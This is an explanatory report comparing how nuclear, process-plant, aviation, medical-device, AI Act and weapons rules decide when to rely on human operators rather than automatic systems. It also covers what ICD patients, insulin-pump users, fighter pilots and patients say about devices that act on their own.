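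These events stand out in hindsight from many others that led to nothing, so each accident was not necessarily easy to foresee. They do show the importance of studying events that end well. Boeing's records, which KNKT cites, list 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stall warning went off during or shortly after take-off. Eighteen crews turned back, three diverted, five carried on to their destination, and the outcome of one flight is unknown. These flights suggest that pilots can usually cope with a false stall warning, which Lion Air 610 alone would not show, and that the accident crew could not cope with the combination of the warning and MCAS.

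Accident reports alone cannot show how often human intervention helps, because they omit interventions that did not end in an accident. Suppose operators at a plant overrule the automatic protection 200 times in ten years, and are right 198 times and wrong twice. If both mistakes end in accidents, investigators will study only those two interventions and find that people caused the harm both times. Accident reports also omit cases where an automatic system successfully corrected an operator's mistake, so the bias can run in either direction.

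Medicine has only a limited record of interventions that worked. In 11 of the 266 reports to the FDA, a user caught the problem in time, for example by noticing that software had calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation. Nobody knows how many nurses have corrected a wrong dose on the screen without reporting it.

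## What engineering standards and laws require of the human role

Engineers who design a reactor or a chemical plant have to decide which emergencies people will handle, and regulators have set rules for when that is acceptable. The rules are based on what each field has concluded from its accidents and experiments, and sometimes on what it could afford. They are easiest to compare by the conditions under which a designer may count on a person to act.

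### Thirty minutes without help

Nuclear regulation is the most explicit about the human role. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a new reactor's safety systems to protect it for about 30 minutes without human help. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, applies this to the faults that a plant must be built to withstand. The systems must start automatically and have enough capacity, for instance enough cooling water, to last the half hour.

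Analysts count time from when the control room receives the signal that a safety system is needed. Suppose they estimate that a crew will notice the fault, diagnose it and plan a response by minute 12, then take five minutes to carry it out. The crew would finish at minute 17, but in the safety case analysts may normally assume only that the crew starts to act at minute 30 and finishes at minute 35. If the plant needs the action completed by minute 33, the design fails, even though a real crew would probably finish in time. The 18 minutes between 12 and 30 are a margin for crews that are slower than estimated.

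The reasoning behind the 30 minutes is that operators are most likely to make a mistake just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and unsure what has happened. If the plant needs nothing from them in that period, their mistakes are less likely to do harm. ONR says the figure does not come from an analysis of how long operators need.

During the half hour, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails. They should not be able to switch off or turn down a working system while the signal that triggered it continues. This rule is meant to prevent mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency cooling within five minutes.

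The rule's weakness is that a faulty sensor can keep triggering an unnecessary action that operators cannot stop. On the 737 MAX, a similar rule would have prevented the pilots from counteracting the automatic nose-down trim, and only their doing so kept the aircraft flying. The rule makes sense for a reactor because unnecessary cooling usually does far less harm than a lack of cooling.

ONR allows exceptions. It may accept that a crane driver will react to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. Older plants can also rely on faster human action, but the plant's operator has to show why automating the action is not reasonably practicable.

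Other nuclear bodies apply the 30-minute figure slightly differently. According to ONR, the Western European regulators' association counts the 30 minutes from the initiating event, so if an alarm comes five minutes later, the crew has 25 minutes left. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives, as an example, 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone has to walk to a valve.

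### How an American plant earns credit for its operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no single waiting period. To "credit" an operator's action means to count on it in the calculations that show a plant is safe, and the NRC requires plants to justify doing this. By 1997 the NRC was worried that more plants were crediting people in place of automatic systems without justifying it. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) restates the agency's position that operators may put a plant in a safe condition, but cannot substitute for the automatic protection of its safety limits. Manual action may occasionally replace a broken automatic system until it is repaired.

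Two cases in the notice show how a plant's analysis can give operators time they might not have in practice. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, tests showed that an emergency pipe could not deliver enough river water after an earthquake. The owner proposed having operators shut off less important uses of the water. To allow time for this, it assumed that an intake canal would survive the earthquake for at least an hour, although the canal was not designed to survive one. The NRC imposed a fine.

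At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency pumps to a new source of water before the tank supplying them ran dry. The approved procedure took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure in a way that left less time, and assumed operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could make the switch in that time if a particular valve failed to close by itself. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so nobody had practised it.

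The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 provides one way to estimate how long operators need. Its first edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), used minimum times to decide whether a designer could leave an action to an operator or had to automate it. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the times in the 1994 edition. In the table, n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, that the action takes.

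| How often the event is expected at one reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min |
| Once in 100 to a million years | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min |

Rarer events get more time, presumably because crews are less familiar with them. A rough check with these figures suggests the NRC was right to worry about Salem, unless the new procedure had fewer steps than the old one. Even if the crew needed no time for diagnosis, eleven manipulations would take 12, 14 or 16 minutes, depending on the kind of event, and all three are longer than 11.3 minutes.

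The evidence for these times is weaker than their precision suggests. Lee and colleagues report that the times come from simulator measurements in the 1980s. Those measurements used older analogue controls. In 1995, the NRC's own advisers objected that the technical basis for the standard was not available for review, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) records that the concern was still unresolved. The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times.

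The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) describes how a plant should show that operators have enough time to act. Engineers calculate the time available from the physics of the accident. Human factors specialists separately estimate the time required, step by step, including any walking and talking. The time available must exceed the time required by a margin, and one acceptable margin is the longest time a crew would need to recover from a single plausible mistake. If the margin is less than 30 minutes, the NRC reviews the analysis more closely. A different group then checks the estimate, and every crew performs the action on a full simulator of the plant.

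Suppose 14 minutes are available for an action, operators are estimated to need 8, and the margin is 4. Five crews take 6, 7, 7, 8 and 11 minutes. Their average of 7.8 is within the estimate, as the NRC requires. But each crew must also finish with the margin to spare, and the slowest needs 11 + 4 = 15 minutes, more than the 14 available, so the action fails. The plant must then change the design or the procedure, and if no manual approach works, it should consider automation. A plant that passes must keep monitoring whether its operators can still perform the action.

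The NRC once considered requiring more automation at existing plants. NRC's *Item B-17* describes a 1982 estimate that assumed automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators about once in 100 during the stressful early part of an accident. Automating half of the early operator actions and a fifth of the later ones would have cost about $72 million. The NRC admitted that a closer analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction, so the estimate gave little basis for a decision. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

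### One failure in ten

Chemical plants and refineries rely on people much sooner. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) call a person's response to an alarm a "great safeguard", because people can recognise false alarms and so avoid needless shutdowns. They think many companies are too reluctant to rely on operators.

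An *independent protection layer* is a safeguard that works even if the others fail. Bridges and colleagues usually count an operator as one only if the operator has more than 5 minutes to do the whole job from the control room, or more than 10 minutes if it involves going out into the plant. The permitted time should normally be no more than half the time before the accident would happen.

If a tank will overflow 40 minutes after its level passes the alarm point, the operator gets at most 20 minutes to respond. If it will overflow after 24 minutes, the operator gets 12, which is still acceptable for a trip to a valve. If it will overflow after 8 minutes, the operator gets 4, and the plant needs an automatic shut-off.

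A response that passes the time test is assumed to fail one time in ten. Bridges and colleagues accept this rate without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, doesn't depend on other people, and can see whether the action worked. Otherwise, the company has to estimate the failure rate in detail or measure it in drills, as it would for the tank that allows 12 minutes.

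The person must also be independent of whatever went wrong. An operator who opened the wrong valve can't count as the safeguard against that mistake, because the tiredness or confusion that caused it may still be there. An alarm can't count as a safeguard either if it depends on the control system whose failure it is supposed to reveal.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, uses the same factor of ten as its main threshold. The guidance to its first edition (IEC, 2003) allows a company to claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk by a factor of up to 10 without following the full standard. The company still needs a written response, a trained operator and enough time for the operator to act. If it claims a larger reduction, the sensor, alarm, person and valve together count as a safety system and must meet the standard. That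 edition has since been replaced, but the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) keeps the threshold at 10 in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

It is hard to justify a claim that operators reduce risk by more than a factor of 10. According to HSE's *Control systems*, operators in a well-designed system typically fail once in every ten demands. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100, but no lower.

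HSE seems to apply the figure of 0.1 to the operator alone, while Bridges and colleagues seem to apply it to the whole layer of protection, including the equipment. Suppose the operator fails 10% of the time, the sensor and the valve 2% each, and the alarm 1%. If these failures are independent, the whole chain fails about 14% of the time, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 7. With HSE's figure for a typical operator, even claiming a factor of 10 is slightly too generous unless the equipment never fails.

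Process plants often use both a person and an automatic shutdown. An alarm sounds first, and if the operator doesn't correct the problem, the shutdown triggers at a higher threshold. If a plant has 100 upsets over its life and operators correct 90, the shutdown system has to deal with only 10. If it fails once in 100 demands, the plant can expect 0.1 accidents, compared with one if the shutdown had to deal with every upset alone. The shutdown doesn't need the operator's approval, so the operator can't delay it and can only help. But this arrangement works only if the danger develops slowly enough to allow time for an alarm before the automatic action.

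### Medicine grades independence without a clock

Medical regulators have considered closed-loop devices but have not settled on a response time in minutes. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives makers non-binding recommendations on design, laboratory and animal testing, and labelling. Lenz's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, a comment on the 2021 draft, pointed out that the patient's body becomes part of the control system while clinicians may become less involved, which creates new kinds of risk. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that the final version added examples of devices and risks at manufacturers' request.

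In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA grades generative AI devices by independence and potential harm, but notes that the line between informing and directing someone may not be sharp. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that starts with general information and gradually becomes more directive. Its grade would then depend on the length of the conversation. The FDA also suspects that patients are less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable, so the same advice could be riskier when given to a patient.

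The FDA is considering testing devices in a way similar to how hospitals assess doctors. A device would first go through standardised tests. For a system that acts by itself, these would include planning and carrying out a multi-step task. The device might then run in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care, so that researchers could compare its output with what clinicians did. The FDA has left open whether it would need new powers to use these ideas.

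Such tests mostly measure the device, whereas the NRC's procedure also times every crew. A hospital that buys a device "with clinician oversight" may have no evidence that its clinicians would catch a wrong order before it took effect.

In early December 2026 the FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety* reports that the agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. Few of them act autonomously so far, so the FDA still has time to decide what the surgeon's role should be before autonomous robots become common.

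The clearest line between human and machine authority in medicine comes from a proposal. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published on 24 November, divide AI systems that support clinical decisions into five levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action and carries it out after a person confirms it |
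| A3 | Acts by itself within set bounds |
| A4 | Manages care by itself and adapts |

The level applies to a particular action in a particular workflow, not to the whole product, so the same software could be at A3 when it reorders a routine blood test and at A2 when it prescribes a drug.

Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. Up to A2, a person must give explicit and informed approval for the specific case before the system acts, but from A3 the system can act without it. For A3 they want a written record of what the system may do and under what conditions, evidence from the place where it will work, and a way to withdraw its authority if those conditions no longer hold. They think A1 or A2 may remain the right choice for some tasks, and don't treat a higher level as progress.

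The word "informed" makes the boundary stricter than it looks. A doctor who approves the eightieth order of the day without reading it has hardly given informed approval. The hospital's paperwork would classify the system as A2, but in practice it would be acting on its own without the safeguards that A3 requires.

Above the boundary, the levels obscure differences that matter in an emergency. A defibrillator vest gives its wearer time to veto a shock, but an implanted defibrillator doesn't. Liu and Liu designed their levels for decision-support software, but if one applied them to defibrillators, both devices would be above the boundary because neither needs explicit approval to deliver a shock. Yet the vest's wearers used the veto to stop many shocks they did not need.

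### A stop button for a device that acts in a second

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many fields at once, from hiring software to AI in machinery. Article 14 requires makers of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many safety uses, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

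- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose the epilepsy implant in the earlier example runs on learned software. A stop button can't prevent a pulse that the wearer doesn't know is coming, but pressing it afterward can prevent the next one. Whether this satisfies Article 14 depends on what the person is supposed to oversee.

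Under the article, oversight applies during the period of use, which for an implant is years, and the measures should fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. On that reading, a wearer who can suspend the device and a neurologist who reviews its record and changes its settings could together provide effective oversight. This seems the better reading, since requiring oversight of each individual pulse would ban any implant fast enough to work, with or without a button. The opposing argument is that the law refers to overriding or reversing an output "in any particular situation", and nobody can reverse a pulse.

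A button alone would still not meet the requirements to understand the device and notice when it malfunctions, and a wearer having a seizure may be unable to press it. "A safe state" is also hard to define for a protective device, because stopping a defibrillator leaves its wearer unprotected, whereas most machines are safer when stopped.

The Act's definition of AI also generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A pump that stops insulin at a fixed threshold could therefore fall outside Article 14, while one that learned its threshold from data might not, even if both stopped at the same moment and gave their wearers the same controls.

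No court has had to decide these questions, because the duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Weapons that may fire first

US policy on autonomous weapons also allows for cases that need a fast response. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed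 attacks. A person must supervise the exempt weapons, which may target objects such as incoming missiles, but not people.

A ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, so the exemption resembles the nuclear preference for automatic protection against fast faults. However, a mistaken reactor shutdown loses electricity, while a gun that mistakes an airliner for a missile kills everyone on board. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also defending against missiles. Limiting the targets to objects doesn't protect people if the computer can't distinguish occupied objects from unoccupied ones.

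Governments have been discussing international limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group was due to finish drafting the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. A 2025 draft called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block a stricter definition. This helps to explain why the wording is broad enough for almost everyone to accept but too vague for most engineers to design to.

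### Why the fields disagree

The rules differ enormously on how soon a designer may rely on a person.

| Setting | Time before a designer may rely on a person |
|---|---|
| New UK reactor | About 30 minutes |
| US reactor, one manipulation, 1994 standard | 7 to 26 minutes |
| Process plant, Bridges and colleagues | More than 5 minutes from the control room, more than 10 in the field |
| Airliner, collision advisory | 5 seconds to start the manoeuvre |
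| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No figure |

The difficulty of diagnosis explains much of this. Reactor operators may have to work out which of many faults has set off a large number of alarms, while a pilot who receives a collision advisory is told exactly what to do. ONR makes an exception for the crane driver for the same reason, and accepts that the 30-minute rule may be of limited value in simpler plants.

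Diagnosis can't explain all the differences, though. Lee and colleagues compare how different plants analyze a break in the pipe that draws water out of the reactor's cooling system. The safety analysis for the American reference design was allowed to count on operator action after 10 minutes. The analysis for Korean plants based on that design assumes 30. The event and reactor type are the same, so most of the difference must come from how cautious the regulators and designers chose to be. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant designer, consider 30 minutes too conservative because a later response makes the calculated accident worse. They also say that Korea would have to check whether the American times suit its own plants before using them.

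The five-second response expected of airline pilots may reflect history more than evidence about pilots. Airlines installed collision warnings long before an autopilot could fly the manoeuvre, so the systems had to rely on pilots. In the European radar data, pilots had correctly followed only about 55% of advisories after 12 seconds. In a refinery, a human response that failed this often would get no credit as a safeguard.

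The assumed failure rates also differ. The NRC's 1982 estimate assumed that operators under stress fail once in 100 demands. HSE considers one failure in 10 typical, and one in 100 the best possible with exceptional care. Both figures could be right, since reactor crews get exceptional training. But the NRC's figure was an assumption in a rough calculation, and a designer who wanted to keep a manual action could cite whichever figure supported it.

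The rules conflict most sharply over whether people should be able to switch a system off. ONR wants operators to be unable to stop a safety system that is responding to a live signal, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop the machine. Nuclear regulators mostly fear that people will interrupt a protection they need, whereas the AI Act is written mainly for systems whose wrong outputs do the harm. An implanted defibrillator can harm a patient either way, so neither rule can be applied to it unchanged. The patient needs some way to end a series of false shocks, but a switch that is easy to press by accident could leave them unprotected when their heart stops.

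Even the NRC's test for nuclear plants, which checks whether a person has enough time to respond, doesn't settle whether the person should have the job, because it leaves out the harm done by each minute of waiting. In the earlier example of the opioid pump, a response was useless after 20 minutes, and the nurse took either 2 minutes or 10. Adding a 5-minute margin for a mistake brings the slower response to 15 minutes, so the nurse would pass the test, yet the patients did better when the pump stopped by itself.

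## What patients, pilots and clinicians say about systems that act alone

*Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,606 Dutch patients who received an implanted defibrillator (ICD) at an average age of 67 and died at an average age of 73. During those years the ICD could shock the heart within seconds without anyone's approval, which is why they had it. But someone dying of cancer or heart failure may no longer want shocks, and a dying heart can produce the fast rhythms that trigger them. Unless somebody turns the shocks off, the ICD can still deliver them because the patient agreed to them years earlier.

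### Shocks in the last days of life

In 2004, Nathan Goldstein and colleagues questioned the next of kin of 100 patients who had died with an implanted defibrillator. According to the Center to Advance Palliative Care's *Annals of Internal Medicine Says Physicians Rarely Discuss Defibrillator Use* (2004), doctors had discussed turning the device off in only 27 cases. In 21 of those, the patient or family chose to turn it off, mostly in the last days, hours or minutes of life. More than a quarter of the patients had received a shock in their last month, and 30% of those patients had received one in their last minutes.

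Relatives may not have known about every conversation. Doctors also probably raised the subject with the patients most likely to agree, so the proportion who made this choice, 21 of 27, may not apply to the other patients.

In *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?*, Gerstenfeld describes a study from Sweden, where pathologists must remove ICDs after death. Researchers read the records stored in 125 working devices, so the findings don't depend on anyone's memory. About half the patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, but half of those patients still had shocks turned on an hour before death. Six patients with an order received an average of 5.6 shocks each during repeated dangerous rhythms. Such an order instructs staff not to attempt resuscitation but doesn't change the ICD's settings. Most of these patients had survived a dangerous rhythm before getting the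 device, so they were probably more prone to shocks than many of today's patients.

In the Dutch study, the share of patients who died with the shocks turned off rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, with almost all the growth before 2015. The share over the whole period was 42%, but this makes practice look worse than it was because it includes patients who died suddenly, when nobody had a reason to turn the shocks off. Excluding sudden deaths and deaths of unknown cause, it was about 50%. The timing is more worrying, because staff who turned off the shocks did so on the patient's last day in a third of cases and more than a month before death in only a quarter.

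### How to turn an ICD off

A technician normally turns off the shocks with a programming device held near the chest. Resuscitation Council UK's *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* (2020) explains that this is painless, doesn't cause death and leaves the pacemaker working. The technician can turn the shocks back on if the patient recovers or changes their mind. In an emergency, staff can stop the shocks by taping a ring magnet to the skin over the ICD. One manufacturer's devices stop responding to the magnet after eight hours, so every seven hours staff have to lift it off for a few seconds and put it back.

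Someone has to be physically present for either method. NHS Highland's *Cardiac devices guidelines* warn that a home visit can be hard to arrange quickly, especially outside office hours. A patient in a remote part of Scotland has to wait for the technician to travel, so a decision made on the last night of life may come too late.

Under UK guidance, professionals must stop the shocks from an implanted defibrillator if a patient who is able to decide asks them to, even if they think the request is unwise. *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, American guidance by Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, gives patients the same right whether or not they are terminally ill. A clinician who personally objects should involve a willing colleague.

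Patients don't always find it easy to have an implanted defibrillator's shocks turned off. For *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’*, Standing, Thomson and colleagues (2021) observed 38 consultations and interviewed 80 patients, relatives and clinicians in England. One patient said that when he asked for the shocks to be turned off, his cardiologist told him he would drop dead as soon as they were. This was false, and the patient took it as an attempt to change his mind. In another case, a cardiologist questioned a dying man's recorded wish to have the shocks turned off and asked his wife to decide on the spot. She said no, and the shocks stayed on until a nurse intervened hours before he died.

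### Consent that nobody revisits

Lampert and colleagues hold that patients may refuse a treatment they once accepted if their goals change, for instance from living longer to suffering less. This lets patients keep control until the end, but only if they know that they can withdraw consent and what would happen if they did.

*Octo- and nonagenarians’ outlook on life and death* (Thylén, Moser and Strömberg, 2018) reports a survey of 229 Swedish ICD patients aged 80 or over. Only 13% had talked to a doctor about what turning off the shocks would involve, while about 40% had discussed replacing the battery. More than a third thought an ICD had to be surgically removed to stop it working, and about as many thought turning off the shocks was the same as euthanasia.

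Telling patients once, before the operation, that doctors can turn off their defibrillator at the end of life may not be enough. Januszkiewicz, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators in Poland Compared with other European Countries*, surveyed 1,809 patients in ten countries. Before the operation, 31% of the Polish patients had heard about this option, compared with 24% elsewhere. But when surveyed, typically five years later, 39% of the Polish patients knew about it, compared with 53% elsewhere.

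General end-of-life planning often doesn't address turning off an ICD either. *Decisions interventions and goals implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy* reports on older ICD patients followed for 18 months. By the end, 88% had a living will, but only about a quarter had discussed turning off the device. In a survey that Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2014) reported, just over half the patients had written advance instructions, and only one patient's mentioned the ICD.

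Patients' stated wishes vary too much to justify turning off the shocks by default when a patient is dying. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient Preferences for Deactivation of Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (2013) summarises a telephone survey of 95 patients who first heard an explanation of the device. In at least one of the situations described, 71% would want it off. For advanced incurable disease, 61% would want it off, compared with 24% for being permanently unable to leave bed. Among the Swedish patients, 34% would keep the shocks in a terminal illness, 15% would keep them even if they came daily, and 40% never wanted to discuss the subject.

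These are predictions by people who mostly weren't dying. Still, a patient who prefers to leave the shocks on is exercising control, even if they never mention it again, as long as they know the shocks can be stopped without surgery. A form they signed years ago, however carefully, doesn't make up for not knowing this. Patients who consented in advance therefore need a reminder when their circumstances change, though they may decline to discuss it.

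Replacing a device when its battery runs down is an obvious occasion to raise the question. In the Dutch study, 11% of the patients had a replacement operation in their last year of life, so somebody had to plan the device's future with them during that year. NHS Highland lists replacement among the times when staff should do so, along with repeated shocks, repeated hospital stays for heart failure and a move to a nursing home.

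Standing and colleagues found that no professional group took primary responsibility for this conversation. Cardiologists rarely saw some patients after the operation, and some of the technicians who saw them regularly felt untrained to have it. Several clinicians also thought it confusing to discuss death while offering a device that prevents it. But one patient said he might not have wanted the ICD if he had known, which is a good reason to tell people beforehand.

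### Insulin users who want to help the pump

Closed-loop insulin pumps make automatic decisions all day, and the people who use them react mainly with relief. Everyone interviewed for *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* described a lighter burden, with phrases such as "on holiday from diabetes". They said they slept better and worried less around meals. However, their questionnaire scores for diabetes distress and confidence about handling low blood sugar did not differ significantly from scores under usual care. At most 17 people completed each questionnaire, so the study could have missed a real improvement. The relief people described in interviews may also have been enthusiasm for a new device that would fade.

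Before trying a hybrid system, the 24 adults, adolescents and parents in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* didn't expect to want much involvement with it. Three months later, once they trusted it, most wanted to collaborate with it. They valued how it corrected mistakes, such as a forgotten mealtime dose, but they wanted to tell it when their routine changed or how hard they were exercising, which is different from wanting to approve or veto doses. They knew things about the next few hours that the sensor couldn't detect, and fully automatic systems have struggled with exercise.

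Users had to watch their diabetes systems for a while before trusting them. Five adolescents in *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* described trusting the system more because they could see their readings, although the readings could also overload and worry them. In *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*, 14 users and 12 partners from an English pilot programme described learning by trial and error and dealing with technical faults. Hiding a pump's readings to spare new users worry might therefore make it harder for them to become less worried over time.

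### What won over fighter pilots

F-16 pilots have more reason than most to resent a machine that takes over, because flying close to the ground is part of their job. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), test pilots' trust in the automatic ground collision avoidance system depended on very few unnecessary activations, an escape manoeuvre that resembled what a pilot would fly, and training that demonstrated that the system worked. Their trust did not depend on having a chance to approve the manoeuvre, which would have defeated the system's purpose.

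Ho, Skoog and colleagues note that the test pilots in their case study had taken part in the system's research and development. Unlike pilots in ordinary squadrons, who receive the finished system, they had influenced its limits and seen it tested. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in the field. The first save, of an F-16 over Syria, came during this research programme, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

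*Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 operational pilots and found that those who considered the system more useful also used it more. Ease of use mattered less directly, and was moderately related to how useful pilots considered the system. The survey can't show whether pilots' good opinion of the system led them to use it more, or the reverse. Whether the system deserves their trust depends on its record of saves and needless activations, not on how much they trust it.

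### Opinions about medical AI

Most people asked about medical AI want a clinician to decide. The largest recent survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), covered 13,806 patients in 43 countries, and 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care. New Atlas reports, on what appears to be the same survey, that 72.9% wanted AI as an assistant and a clinician making the final decision, while 6.6% wanted diagnosis by a doctor alone and only 4.4% supported diagnosis by AI alone. About 70% wanted AI that could explain its conclusions, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

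Smaller surveys from 2026 found similar views. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* surveyed 162 hospital outpatients when they came for scans. Of these, 78% thought AI in health care would be useful, but 71% wanted doctors to be responsible for decisions involving it, and opposition to autonomous decisions was strong. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of hospital patient councils rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Letting AI make treatment decisions by itself averaged 1.38, compared with 4.48 for informing all patients about how AI is used and 3.33 for a right to opt out. The council members were mostly highly educated and nearly all white, so other patients may feel differently.

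The answers depend heavily on the task. Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* reports that 69% of patients were "totally comfortable" with AI renewing or prescribing medication completely on its own. That figure calls for caution because the company sells clinical software and respondents may have been thinking of a routine repeat prescription. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes another survey from that year, in which accuracy mattered most and a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit involving AI.

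People's reported behavior doesn't always match their stated preferences. *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (Lindell) describes an Ohio State University poll of 1,007 American adults. In the poll, 42% were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024, yet 51% had used AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. Both results make sense if people mind AI less when they make the final decision themselves.

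Doctors also want the final decision, and 99% of those polled by Sermo, a commercial network for physicians, said physicians should keep it. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that more than 81% of American physicians now use AI at work, while nearly half strongly oppose patients using it to interpret scans or pathology results without a physician. Clinicians who want the final decision may still make it poorly, as the nurses with misleading predictions showed.

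### What each group asks for

| Group | Clearest request | Experience of the system |
|---|---|---|
| People with ICDs | A part in deciding when the shocks stop | Live with it, though many have never had a shock |
| Insulin pump users | A way to tell it about exercise and changes of routine | Use it every day |
| F-16 test pilots | No interference with normal flying, and proof that it works | Flew it, and some helped to develop it |
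| Patients asked about medical AI | A clinician's final decision, an explanation, and to know when AI is in use | Often have to imagine it |
| Physicians | The final decision | Use AI mostly for summaries and paperwork |

Over 90% of the patients in the European ICD survey wanted to help decide whether to turn off the device. People who live with fast automatic systems mostly ask to influence them beforehand or stop them later, while those who want a person to give approval are answering questions about AI in general.

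Experience and selection may each explain part of this difference. People who dislike a machine acting alone can refuse an implant or give up a pump, and then they don't appear in surveys of users. The tasks also differ. Someone who wants a doctor to choose between surgery and drugs may still want a defibrillator to act before the doctor arrives.

### People who have never met a failure

Patients can form opinions about a device with little experience of what it does. In *Attitudes of older adults with serious competing health risks*, three quarters of 44 ICD patients thought the device had no potential harms. Of the 21 who had received a shock, 8 could name a harm, compared with 3 of the 23 who hadn't. Many patients also overestimated the benefit, and 43% thought an ICD improved survival by 50 percentage points.

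Serious failures are rarer than shocks, so small studies will usually miss them. Suppose an insulin pump fails dangerously once in 20 years of use. If 24 people each use one for three months, that is six years of use in total, and the chance that none of them has such a failure is about three in four. Their satisfaction with the pump would be weak evidence of how they would feel after waking up in an ambulance. In experiments with diagnostic aids, people who had seen the aid fail checked it more carefully afterwards, so a failure could change what users ask for as well as how much they trust the device.

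Patients who received shocks as they died can't answer a survey. Researchers can ask relatives, who saw the shocks but didn't feel them, or check the device's record for the time of each shock. The record doesn't show whether the patient still wanted to be shocked.
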